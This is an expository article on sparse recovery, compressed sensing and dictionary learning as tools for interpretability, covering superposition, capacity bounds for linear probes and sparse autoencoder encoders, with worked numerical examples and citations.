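# Sparse recovery and high-dimensional statistics as tools for understanding the internals of large neural networks

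## The sparse model of a layer's activations

Sparse recovery is the mathematics of reconstructing a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Statisticians and engineers developed it for problems such as reconstructing a medical scan from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. It is now also used in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. A layer of a large language model produces a few thousand numbers at a time. These numbers seem to carry information about far more distinct properties of the text than there are numbers, but any one passage has only a few of those properties.

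Both problems can be written as $y = Az$. An engineer knows $A$ and $y$ and solves for $z$, but somebody studying a network knows only $y$ and has to find $A$ as well.

### Activation vectors and feature directions

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector, $y$, and $d$ is the width of the layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can record as many activation vectors as they like, but it is hard to find out what the vectors mean.

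The obvious approach is to read the coordinates, or neurons, one at a time, and this sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a study mostly from the AI company Anthropic, reports that some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many others respond to several unrelated properties.

So researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". (The definition is loose, and people in the field know it: Elhage and colleagues go through three candidates and lean towards one without insisting on it.) The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $a_i$ in the $d$-dimensional space, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of these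 directions:

$$y = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m .$$

Here $m$ is the number of features and $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this input, which is zero if the feature is absent. Only this last step, from feature values to activations, is linear. Whether a text is in French, for example, depends on its letters in a complicated way, and the earlier layers have to compute this first.

Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In a similar test on images, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture with both. The first two activation vectors added up to roughly the third. The same held for photographs of a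 dog and a cat. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten sums of two things each are too few to establish a general law, and an object's pose fits the scheme badly because it is circular.

### One equation, too many solutions

Put the $m$ directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows, and stack the $m$ values in a column $z$. The sum becomes $y = Az$. (Real activations will have a remainder that no feature explains, so a more careful version adds a noise term.)

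The model assumes that $m$ is larger than $d$, perhaps much larger. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, mentions thousands of dimensions and millions of concepts. More than $d$ directions cannot all be perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so some of them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The model also assumes that $z$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero, with $k$ far below $m$. For example, a paragraph on French tax law has nothing in it about dog breeds or chess openings, so the entries for those concepts would be zero.

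Without sparsity the equation is hopeless. It has $d$ equations in $m$ unknowns, so there are at least $m-d$ independent vectors $n$ with $An = 0$, and adding any multiple of one of them to a solution gives another solution. A case small enough to do by hand has $d = 2$ and $m = 3$, with

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1), \qquad a_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Suppose the activation vector is $y = (3, 4)$. Since $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 - a_3 = 0$, every vector of the form $z = (0.6t,\ 0.8t,\ 5 - t)$ solves the equation. At $t = 5$, features 1 and 2 are active, with values 3 and 4. At $t = 0$, only feature 3 is active, with value 5. For every other $t$, all three are active. Only the solution at $t = 0$ has a single nonzero entry, so someone who knew in advance that $k = 1$ could determine $z$.

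More generally, suppose two different $k$-sparse vectors $z$ and $z'$ gave the same $y$. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would send it to zero. This is impossible if every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, so under that condition there is at most one $k$-sparse solution. The condition requires $2k \le d$. In the two-dimensional example, $k = 2$ violates this bound, and $(0, 0, 5)$ and $(3, 4, 0)$ are both solutions.

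### Finding the sparse solution

The most literal measure of sparsity is the L0 count,

$$\|z\|_0 = \#\{i : z_i \neq 0\},$$

which is simply the number of active features. Minimising it subject to $Az = y$ gives the sparsest explanation of $y$. Unfortunately the problem is NP-hard in general, and Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, knew of essentially no better method than going through all subsets of columns. With $m = 100$ and $k = 25$ there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ subsets.

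The way round this is to replace the count with the L1 norm,

$$\|z\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^m |z_i| ,$$

the total amount of activity regardless of sign. Basis pursuit is the problem

$$\min_z \|z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = y ,$$

or in words, take the exact explanation with the least total activity. This is a linear program, and standard software solves it quickly.

Minimising the L1 norm tends to produce zeros because of the norm's geometry, even though it doesn't count them. The vectors with a given L1 norm form a diamond whose corners lie on the coordinate axes, where most entries are zero. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is the point where a diamond growing from the origin first touches the set of solutions, and this tends to be at a corner or a low-dimensional edge. In the example, $(0, 0, 5)$ has the smallest L1 norm of any solution, 5, compared with 7 for $(3, 4, 0)$.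 Minimising Euclidean length instead gives $(1.5, 2, 2.5)$, in which all three features are active.

If the measurements contain noise, insisting on $Az = y$ makes little sense. The Lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, trades accuracy against activity:

$$\min_z \ \|y - Az\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

A coefficient stays at zero unless making it nonzero reduces the squared error by more than it increases the $\lambda$ penalty. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients. In the example, for any $\lambda$ below 10, the Lasso gives $(0, 0, 5 - \lambda/2)$. The feature is right, but its coefficient is too small.

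### Overlap between directions

Basis pursuit returns the sparsest solution for some matrices and not for others, and the difference lies in how the columns overlap. Scale every column to length 1. The coherence of $A$ is

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |a_i \cdot a_j| ,$$

the overlap of the worst pair. To see what it does, take the crudest way to read a feature, which is to project $y$ onto its direction:

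$$a_i \cdot y = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \,(a_i \cdot a_j) .$$

The sum on the right is the interference, the error that other active features cause. It is at most $\mu$ times their total activity. In the three-direction example, $\mu = 0.8$, and projecting $y$ onto $a_2$ gives 4 even though feature 2 is off.

Levine gives a milder example, in which five feature directions in a plane form a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active at value 1, projecting onto the first feature's direction gives 1.31. If the second feature is instead one of the two on the far side of the pentagon, the result is 0.19. Coherence records only the overlap of the worst pair, so it is easy to compute but often too pessimistic.

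The restricted isometry property, which Candes and Tao introduced, looks at groups of columns. The constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1 - \delta_k)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Az\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta_k)\|z\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every } k\text{-sparse } z .$$

If $\delta_k$ is small, $A$ nearly preserves the length of every $k$-sparse vector, even though it must send many dense vectors to zero. When the columns have length 1, $\delta_2$ equals the coherence. The uniqueness argument above then becomes the statement that if $\delta_{2k} < 1$, $A$ cannot send the difference of two distinct $k$-sparse vectors to zero.

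A unique solution can still be hard to find, so efficient recovery is usually guaranteed by a somewhat stronger condition. In the sharp form that Levine quotes, basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector exactly if $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. This condition isn't necessary, since basis pursuit also works in the toy example, where $\delta_2 = 0.8$. Matrices with random Gaussian entries satisfy the condition with high probability once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k \log(m/k)$, and most estimates of how many features a layer can hold are based on this formula.

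### What is known in each setting

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries, when the measurement matrix is known. Its terms correspond to those of the sparse model of activations as follows.

| Symbol | Compressed sensing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | the signal (unknown) | the feature values on one input (unknown) |
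| $A$ | the measurement matrix (chosen by the engineer) | the feature directions (unknown) |
| $y$ | the measurements (recorded) | the activation vector (recorded) |
| $m$ | the length of the signal (known) | the number of features (unknown) |
| $k$ | the number of nonzero entries (assumed small) | the number of active features (unknown) |

An engineer can choose a good $A$, such as a random one, but a network's matrix comes from training, which is not designed to give small isometry constants. The weights also do not include a list of the feature directions, and Klindt and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the matrix is known. Even with a complete list, checking whether the theorems apply would be hard, because computing the isometry constants of a large matrix is NP-hard.

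A researcher therefore has to estimate $A$ and the values $z$ together, a task known as dictionary learning, in which the estimated matrix is called the dictionary. One activation vector is not enough to determine the dictionary, since any dictionary with that vector as a column would explain it with $k = 1$. The constraint comes from requiring a single dictionary to explain millions of activation vectors sparsely. No amount of data can determine the scale or order of the columns, because doubling the length of a column and halving its coefficients leaves $y$ unchanged, as does renumbering the features. The dictionary is identifiable if the data determine everything else about it.

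Another mismatch is that an engineer can run any algorithm on $y$, including basis pursuit, whereas Elhage and colleagues point out that their small networks have only a single linear map and a nonlinear function to recover the features. Such a network may be unable to recover features that basis pursuit could separate, so the theorems give an upper bound on what it can use.

### Where the model came from

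The idea of learning $A$ from data is older than compressed sensing and began with research on vision. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, represented small patches of photographs as weighted sums of basis functions and sought basis functions that would let most of the weights be near zero. They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. One penalty they tried was the absolute value, which makes the objective that of the Lasso with $A$ unknown. The procedure alternated between finding the best weights for each patch and adjusting the basis functions to lower the average objective.

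After about 400,000 presentations of $16 \times 16$ patches from ten nature photographs, the 192 basis functions had become small, oriented, edge-like patterns. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to much the same patterns. Principal component analysis, which looks for orthogonal directions of greatest variance, does not produce them. Olshausen and Field also ran a cleaner test, on artificial images composed from known sparse ingredients, and the method recovered the ingredients, including ones that overlapped. This first dictionary had fewer basis functions than the 256 pixels in a patch. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) took up the case $m > d$. Olshausen and Field used the sparse $z$ to represent biological neurons, whereas interpretability researchers apply the same mathematics with artificial neurons as the dense $y$.

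Compressed sensing followed a few years later, with $A$ known and a much stronger guarantee. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) took a standard test image from medical imaging and kept its Fourier coefficients, the strengths of its component waves, along only 22 lines through the frequency plane. Setting the missing coefficients to zero produced severe artefacts. Choosing the image that matched the kept coefficients and had the least total variation, roughly the L1 norm of its changes in brightness, recovered the original exactly. They also proved that basis pursuit recovers a signal of length $m$ from about $d$ randomly chosen frequencies, with high probability, as long as $k$ is at most a constant times $d/\log m$.

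The choice of measurements matters, as they showed with a signal made of $\sqrt{m}$ evenly spaced spikes. Its Fourier transform is zero at all but $\sqrt{m}$ frequencies, so someone who measures only the other frequencies records nothing but zeros. David Donoho proved related results in the same years, and both lines of work appeared in journals in 2006. The early guarantees were conservative. For a Gaussian matrix with $d = m/2$, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only if fewer than about one entry in 4,000 was nonzero, but in their experiments it worked with up to about 17 per cent of entries nonzero.

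Meanwhile, language researchers had begun applying sparse coding to word embeddings. Klindt and colleagues list several such studies from 2010 to 2015. In one, human judges picked the odd word out of a list 71 per cent of the time when the lists came from sparse codes, against 57 per cent for the raw embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) made explicit the idea that one vector is a superposition of meanings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. In their account, the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the act of fastening), and each weight reflects how often that sense occurs.

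They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single invented words, retraining the embedding, and comparing each new vector with the predicted mixture. The cosine was about 0.9 with a few invented words, and stayed above 0.7 when they had replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues saw that the sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, since infinitely many combinations give the same vector. So they made all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 columns in 300 dimensions, with each word using at most five columns. They chose the dictionary size and the limit of five by experiment. For "tie", the five columns lay near words for clothes, league seasons, drawn scores, electrical cables and operatic voices. The opera column is a mistake, and they say the last one or two columns often are.

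Elhage and colleagues cite this work as the earliest mention of superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Others had since proposed that superposition explains why some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The 2022 study demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect. In one experiment, a network had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented all five, in overlapping directions. A version without the final nonlinear function never represented more features than it had dimensions.

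The researchers chose the features in these experiments, so they could check every column of $A$. They could not do this for a real language model, where the features were unknown, and they wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over. For real models, they suggested treating the search for directions as a dictionary learning problem. Most later work has attempted this with a small trained network called a sparse autoencoder.

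## How many features a layer can hold

How many features a layer can hold depends on how one reads them back. A layer with a single dimension is enough to show this. Suppose it has to store two features that are never negative and rarely active. It can give them opposite directions, so that the activation is

$$y = z_1 - z_2 .$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work this case through with each feature equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. One decoder uses the ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$ that many networks apply after a matrix multiplication. It takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ as its estimate of $z_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ as its estimate of $z_2$. If only feature 1 is active, $y = 1$ and the estimates are 1 and 0, as they should be. The decoder fails only when both features are active, because then $y = 0$, the same as when neither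 is. This happens with probability $p^2$, and the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

For $p = 0.01$ that is about 99 per cent, and it tends to 100 per cent as the features get rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply $y$ by a number and add a constant. The two features contribute equally to the variance of $y$, so the best linear estimate of either one explains exactly half of its variance, however rare they are. Whenever feature 2 is active, the linear estimate of feature 1 moves the wrong way, whereas the ReLU cuts it off at zero. (One practical consequence is that a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.)

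If three features are assigned directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU decoder can recover them exactly as long as only one is active. If all three are active at the same value, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. No decoder can then distinguish this input from one with no active features. A statement about capacity therefore has to specify the decoder, the number of active features, and whether the decoder must recover every combination of them.

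### The cap from compressed sensing

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses $z$ to $Az$, then tries to recover $z$ by multiplying $Az$ by a second matrix, adding a bias (a constant for each output) and applying the ReLU. Any lower bound on the dimension that sparse recovery needs therefore also limits how many features the toy model can hold in superposition.

They prove that if $A$ has the restricted isometry property and the network's output is very close to $z$ for every $k$-sparse $z$, then $d$ is at least a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. The proof turns the network into a recovery algorithm that keeps the $k$ largest outputs to identify the active features, then solves $y = Az$ for those features alone. A 2010 theorem of Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff rules out such an algorithm when $d$ is smaller than the bound.

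At first sight the logarithm leaves a lot of room. With $k$ fixed, $m$ could grow exponentially with $d$. But in the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, so $k$ is about $pm$ and grows with every feature added. The bound then becomes

$$d \;\ge\; C\, m\, p \log(1/p)$$

for some constant $C$, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. With $C = 1$ and natural logarithms (used throughout), features that are active 1 per cent of the time could number about 22 per dimension, and features active one time in 10,000 about 1,100 per dimension.

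Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the connection is not entirely straightforward, since a trained matrix need not have the restricted isometry property and their networks often ignore some features. The theorem's limit applies to a network that recovers every feature, and it doesn't predict how many features a trained network will keep.

### One fixed linear readout

The cap applies to any algorithm, however elaborate, but the next layer of a network starts by multiplying the activation vector by a fixed matrix. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask what that restriction costs. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the familiar $y = Az$. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ with

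$$|\,b_i \cdot y - z_i\,| < \epsilon$$

for every $k$-sparse $z$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$. Researchers have often treated the two as the same thing, and Garg and colleagues prove that they need different widths.

If any decoder is allowed, basis pursuit makes do with $d$ of order $k \log(m/k)$, as before. With linear probes and a fixed $\epsilon$, $d$ of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and

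$$d \;\ge\; c_\epsilon\, \frac{k^2}{\log k} \log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary, where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$. Width therefore has to grow almost with the square of the number of active features, instead of in proportion to it.

The proof that $k^2 \log m$ is enough uses random columns. Each entry of $A$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, with the sign chosen by a coin flip. Every column then has length 1, and the dot product of two columns is an average of $d$ random signs, so it exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, and all of their dot products are likely to stay below $\mu$ once $d$ exceeds roughly $4 \log m / \mu^2$. If each column serves as its own probe, at most $k$ active features disturb a reading, each by at most $\mu$. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ therefore keeps the total error below $\epsilon$ and gives $d \approx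 4k^2 \log m/\epsilon^2$. The square appears because overlaps shrink only like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

Showing that no other choice of directions and probes does much better is harder. The overlaps $C_{ij} = b_i \cdot a_j$ form an $m \times m$ matrix $C$. Its diagonal entries must be within $\epsilon$ of 1, and its rank is at most $d$ because every entry is a dot product of two $d$-dimensional vectors. Suppose row $i$ had $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\epsilon/k$ in size. At least $k$ of them would share a sign, and an input with only $k$ of those features active would produce an error of more than $\epsilon$ in the reading of feature $i$. A working readout therefore can't have such a row, and the remaining step is to prove that a small $d$ forces one to exist.

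For this, Garg and colleagues combine two older theorems. Noga Alon proved the first, that a matrix with $n$ rows, ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than $\eta$ everywhere else must have rank at least of order $\log n / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$. Applying it to all of $C$ with $\eta = \epsilon/k$ yields only one large off-diagonal entry, which is not enough, so they apply it to the square block for each subset of $r = m/(4k+1)$ features. Every block also has rank at most $d$, so if $d$ is too small, every such subset contains a pair of features that interfere.

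The features then form the vertices of a graph, with an edge between each interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, if every set of $r$ vertices contains an edge, the graph has at least $m^2/(2r) - m/2$ edges. Each edge corresponds to at least one large entry of $C$, so by averaging over the $m$ rows, at least one row has $2k$ large entries, which is the contradiction.

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

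The lower bound has to account for $C$, and not just the overlaps between the feature directions, because a feature's probe need not point the same way as its direction. How well a feature can be read depends on the angles between its probe and the other features' directions. Suppose the only two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier two-dimensional example. Their cosine is 0.6, but the probes $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ read both features without error, since each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction and has dot product 1 with its own.

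With more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a perfect probe, but the same freedom remains. Garg and colleagues build an extreme case from nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$. They add one long vector to every $c_i$ to get the representation vectors, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to get the probes. With suitable parameters, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.99, as do any two probes, while each feature's probe has a cosine of only about 0.01 with its own representation vector. The readings are still accurate to within $\epsilon$ at a width of order $k^2 \log m$.

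Such an arrangement requires vectors about ten times longer than the $c_i$, and it raises the constant in the bound by a factor of about 14,000. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and $\epsilon$ is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its own feature's direction. The distinction still matters in practice, because researchers need $a_i$ to change what a network does by adding a feature to its activations, but $b_i$ to detect the feature. High coherence of $A$ also doesn't by itself prove that the features are hard to read.

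### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues prove that a ReLU does not remove the $k^2$ requirement, although it was essential in the one-dimensional layer. In their setting, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the readout only has to decide whether feature $i$ is active. It does this by checking whether $\sigma(b_i \cdot y + t_i)$ is positive, for some bias $t_i$ and some increasing function $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the check amounts to comparing $b_i \cdot y$ with a threshold, and the argument with the graph works much as before. If $d$ is too small, some feature has $k$ others whose combined overlaps with its probe are so strong that no threshold gives the right answer for every input. The lower bound on $d$ is again of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

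This is consistent with the first example, where the ReLU removed negative interference. A threshold at zero does this without shrinking the readings of active features. Positive interference from several features at once passes through, and a bias negative enough to suppress it also shrinks those readings. The ReLU can greatly improve average accuracy, as it did with two rare features, without changing how the width must grow if the layer has to recover every input correctly.

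The toy model computes its output with just a linear map, a bias and a ReLU, so it would need a width nearly quadratic in $k$ to recover every $k$-sparse input. The upper limit on the number of features that Elhage and colleagues took from compressed sensing could therefore be tighter.

### A million features, a hundred active

Suppose a layer stores $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, of which $k = 100$ are active on any given input. The theorems don't determine the constants, so the table sets them all to one. The last column starts from a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, and works backward.

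| Readout, for every $k$-sparse input | Order of $d$ | $d$ for $k = 100$ | $k$ at $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | $k \log(m/k)$ | about 920 | about 545 |
| Linear probes, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | about 20,000 | about 38 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | $k^2 \log m$ | about 138,000 | about 17 |

On these figures, a layer of ordinary width can easily hold a million features if something downstream can recover them by sparse optimisation, but it is about five times too narrow if they all have to be read with linear probes.

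The gap is large, but the figures illustrate scaling and shouldn't be taken as estimates. The lower bound for numerical readings assumes that $\epsilon$ exceeds $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which here is 2.24, more than twice the largest value a feature can take. With the constant from the random-column proof and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the upper bound is 2.2 million dimensions, more than enough to give each of the million features its own dimension.

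The formulas are more useful for showing which quantity most increases the number of dimensions needed. Doubling the number of features to two million adds only about 70 dimensions to the 920. Doubling the number active at once, to 200, raises the 920 to about 1,700 and the 20,000 to about 64,000.

### Every input, or almost every input

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves what looks like the opposite result, that a width of order $k \log m$ is enough for a linear readout. The set-up is as follows. Fix any set of $k$ active features, with values between $-1$ and $1$. Draw the $m$ directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and use each direction as its own probe. Without noise, all $m$ readings are then within $\epsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that

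$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2m}{\delta} .$$

For the million features above, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions, including the constant.

The difference between $k$ and $k^2$ comes from how the interference adds up. A reading picks up $k$ overlaps, each of a size around $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt{d}$, which stays below a fixed $\epsilon$ only if $d$ is of order $k^2$. Overlaps between random directions have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and for this $d$ of order $k$ will do. (The logarithm is the price of getting all $m$ readings right at once.)

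Both theorems are correct, but they guarantee different things. Vompa fixes the active set before drawing the directions, while Garg and colleagues fix the directions first and require them to work for every active set, including the worst one. There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 features out of a million. A 1 per cent failure rate means that a random dictionary fails, on average, on up to 1 per cent of them. To rule out failure on any of them by the same argument, $\delta$ would have to be smaller than $10^{-442}$. Then $\log(1/\delta)$ is about $k \log(m/k)$, and Vompa's formula goes back to order $k^2 \log(m/k)$. For features that are 0 or 1, it gives about 830,000 dimensions.

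One can also keep the dictionary fixed and make the inputs random. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) does this for 0-or-1 features and the toy model's readout, requiring only that the nonzero outputs belong to the active features. If each feature is active independently with probability $k/m$, and the directions are evenly spread with low coherence, the readout is correct with high probability for $k$ well below $d/\log m$. If it must be correct for every active set, even the best-spread directions allow only about $\sqrt{d}$ active features.

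They also give an exact test for the worst case. For each feature, the test adds up the $k$ largest positive overlaps with other features, which is the most that could make it look active when it isn't. It then adds the magnitudes of the $k-1$ most negative overlaps, which is the most that could hide the feature when it is active. A bias that works for every input with at most $k$ active features exists exactly when this total is below $\|a_i\|^2$ for every $i$. Anyone who has the dictionary can compute this total, unlike the isometry constants.

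The simplest case is an equiangular tight frame, a set of unit vectors in which every pair overlaps by the same amount, and as little as possible for that many vectors. If such a frame exists for a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.016, and the test would allow up to 32 active features.

The growth rates $d/\log m$ and $\sqrt{d}$ suggest that the typical-case figure is much larger at the same width, but the size of the gap also depends on the constants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive sharp constants for Gaussian random directions and random active sets in *The Ball and the Box*. An inactive feature's reading is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$, and an active feature's reading has nearly the same spread around 1. The largest of the million inactive readings will be about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above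 the mean. Keeping it below a threshold of $1/2$ takes $d \approx 8k \log m$, or about 11,000 dimensions for $k = 100$.

A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is not the best one. Inactive features outnumber active ones by ten thousand to one, so their extremes are larger, and it pays to raise the threshold and leave them more room. With the best choice the requirement falls to

$$d \approx 2k\left(\sqrt{\log (m-k)} + \sqrt{\log k}\right)^2 ,$$

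which is about 6,900 dimensions. Solved for $k$ at a width of 4,096, the same formula gives about 62 active features, roughly twice the 32 that the ideal frame would handle in the worst case. The gap is wider for one and the same random dictionary, since the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for Gaussian directions guarantees only two active features at this size in the worst case (though the true number may be higher).

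The relevant guarantee depends on what the readout is for. A network trained to do well on average can tolerate a rare misreading, so the typical case is probably the better guide to what training could exploit. A probe that must keep working on inputs chosen by an adversary needs a worst-case guarantee. The typical-case theorems also assume that which features are active is unrelated to how their directions overlap, but features in real text don't occur together at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions and so support each other's readings, and points out that a model may still have to represent "Christmas in July". Theorems that assume independent random draws don't cover either situation.

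### The extra width needed to compute

So far the layer has only had to store features for someone else to read. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French and about tax law" from "French" and "about tax law". If the features are 0 or 1, this is a logical AND, which can be computed by applying a threshold to the sum of the two readings.

Li and colleagues calculate how wide the stored vector must be for such thresholds to get the ANDs of all pairs right. With a million features and 100 active, their formulas give between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, compared with 6,900 for reading the features themselves with the best threshold. The figure depends on where the threshold is set and on what counts as success. Making the expected number of errors vanish takes more width than making it likely that there are no errors, because the ANDs share inputs. One bad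 reading makes many ANDs wrong at once, so failures are rare but come in large batches, which raises the average number of errors.

A factor of three or four in width is modest, but under this count every AND has its own threshold unit. A million features form 500 billion pairs, while a real layer has a few thousand neurons. As Garg and colleagues remark, the next layer can apply only as many probes as it has neurons, no matter how many features are readable in principle.

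Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, therefore count neurons. They ask how many a network needs to compute $m'$ new features when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. Their lower bound comes from counting possible tasks. Take $m'$ different pairs of input features and require the network to output their ANDs in a specified order. There are $m'!$ possible orders, and each one needs different parameters, so describing the parameters takes about $\log_2 (m'!)$ bits, which is of order $m' \log m'$. A network with a fixed number of $d \times d$ weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has only order $d^2$ bits. Hence

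$$d \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

for some constant $c$. A more careful version of the argument allows the network to be wrong on some inputs. Read the other way, $d$ neurons can compute at most order $d^2/\log d$ features, whereas $d$ dimensions can store exponentially many if only a fixed number are active at a time. For a million features and constants of one, computing takes about 3,700 neurons and storing takes about 14 dimensions.

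Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound, with order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and no errors. Their method treats inputs differently depending on how many outputs they affect. Inputs that affect few outputs, which they expect to be the usual case, go into channels set aside for those outputs. The channels overlap, so they need far fewer neurons than there are outputs. Later work by Adler and others found the same kind of routing in small networks trained in the ordinary way. However, the construction assumes that very few inputs are active, and extending it to $k$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by order $k 2^k \log m$, which is impractical for $k = 100$.

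The lower bound is also limited to architectures that can be set up to compute *any* of the $m'!$ ordered lists. Shi and colleagues stress that one particular function may need a much smaller network. They describe a construction by Hänni and others that computes the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ features with only about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of active features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of $-1$, so it switches on only when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives a readout of their AND. Other active features sometimes switch those neurons on too, but not often if few are active. The construction can be smaller than Adler and Shavit's bound because the list of outputs is always the same, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among lists.

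When the weights must encode such a choice, the amount of information a network's parameters hold limits how many features it can compute. Adler and Shavit therefore propose the parameter count, which grows with the square of the width, as the better estimate of that number.

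## Reading out the active features when the directions are known

Suppose the dictionary $A$ is complete and correct, so every feature direction is known. The remaining task is to determine which features are active in a given activation vector $y$, and how strongly. The method that needs the least computation takes one dot product per feature. More accurate methods repeatedly subtract the contribution of the features found so far and search the remainder. The extra computation adds up because a language model produces a new activation vector for every token.

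The pentagon of five unit directions from the first section is small enough to try each method by hand. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and all other pairs have $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. Feature values here are never negative.

### One pass

Let feature 1 have the value 1 and the others be off. Then $y = a_1$, and the five dot products are

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

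A ReLU removes the negative readings, but both neighbours still seem to be active at 0.31. Adding a bias of $-0.31$ before the ReLU sets their readings to zero and lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.69. Multiplying the output by 1.45 would restore that reading to 1. But if the true value of feature 1 is 0.3, the bias reduces its reading to zero, and multiplication can't recover it. If the true value is 2, the neighbours read 0.62 before the bias, so they still seem to be active after it.

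This is an example of a one-pass encoder,

$$\hat z = \sigma(By + t),$$

where the rows of $B$ are the probes, $t$ holds the biases and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder of this kind, trained together with a dictionary, and each coordinate of its output is a latent. Using one trained encoder for all inputs, instead of solving a new problem for each, is amortised inference.

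Other choices of $\sigma$ do better on the pentagon. JumpReLU leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. With a threshold of 0.31, it recovers the value 1 but still returns zero for the value 0.3. TopK keeps the $K$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero, and with $K = 1$ it recovers both values. It makes errors when the number of active features varies. With $K = 2$ and only feature 1 active, it also keeps one neighbour's reading of 0.31. If features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, $K = 2$ selects the right pair but returns 1.31 for each.

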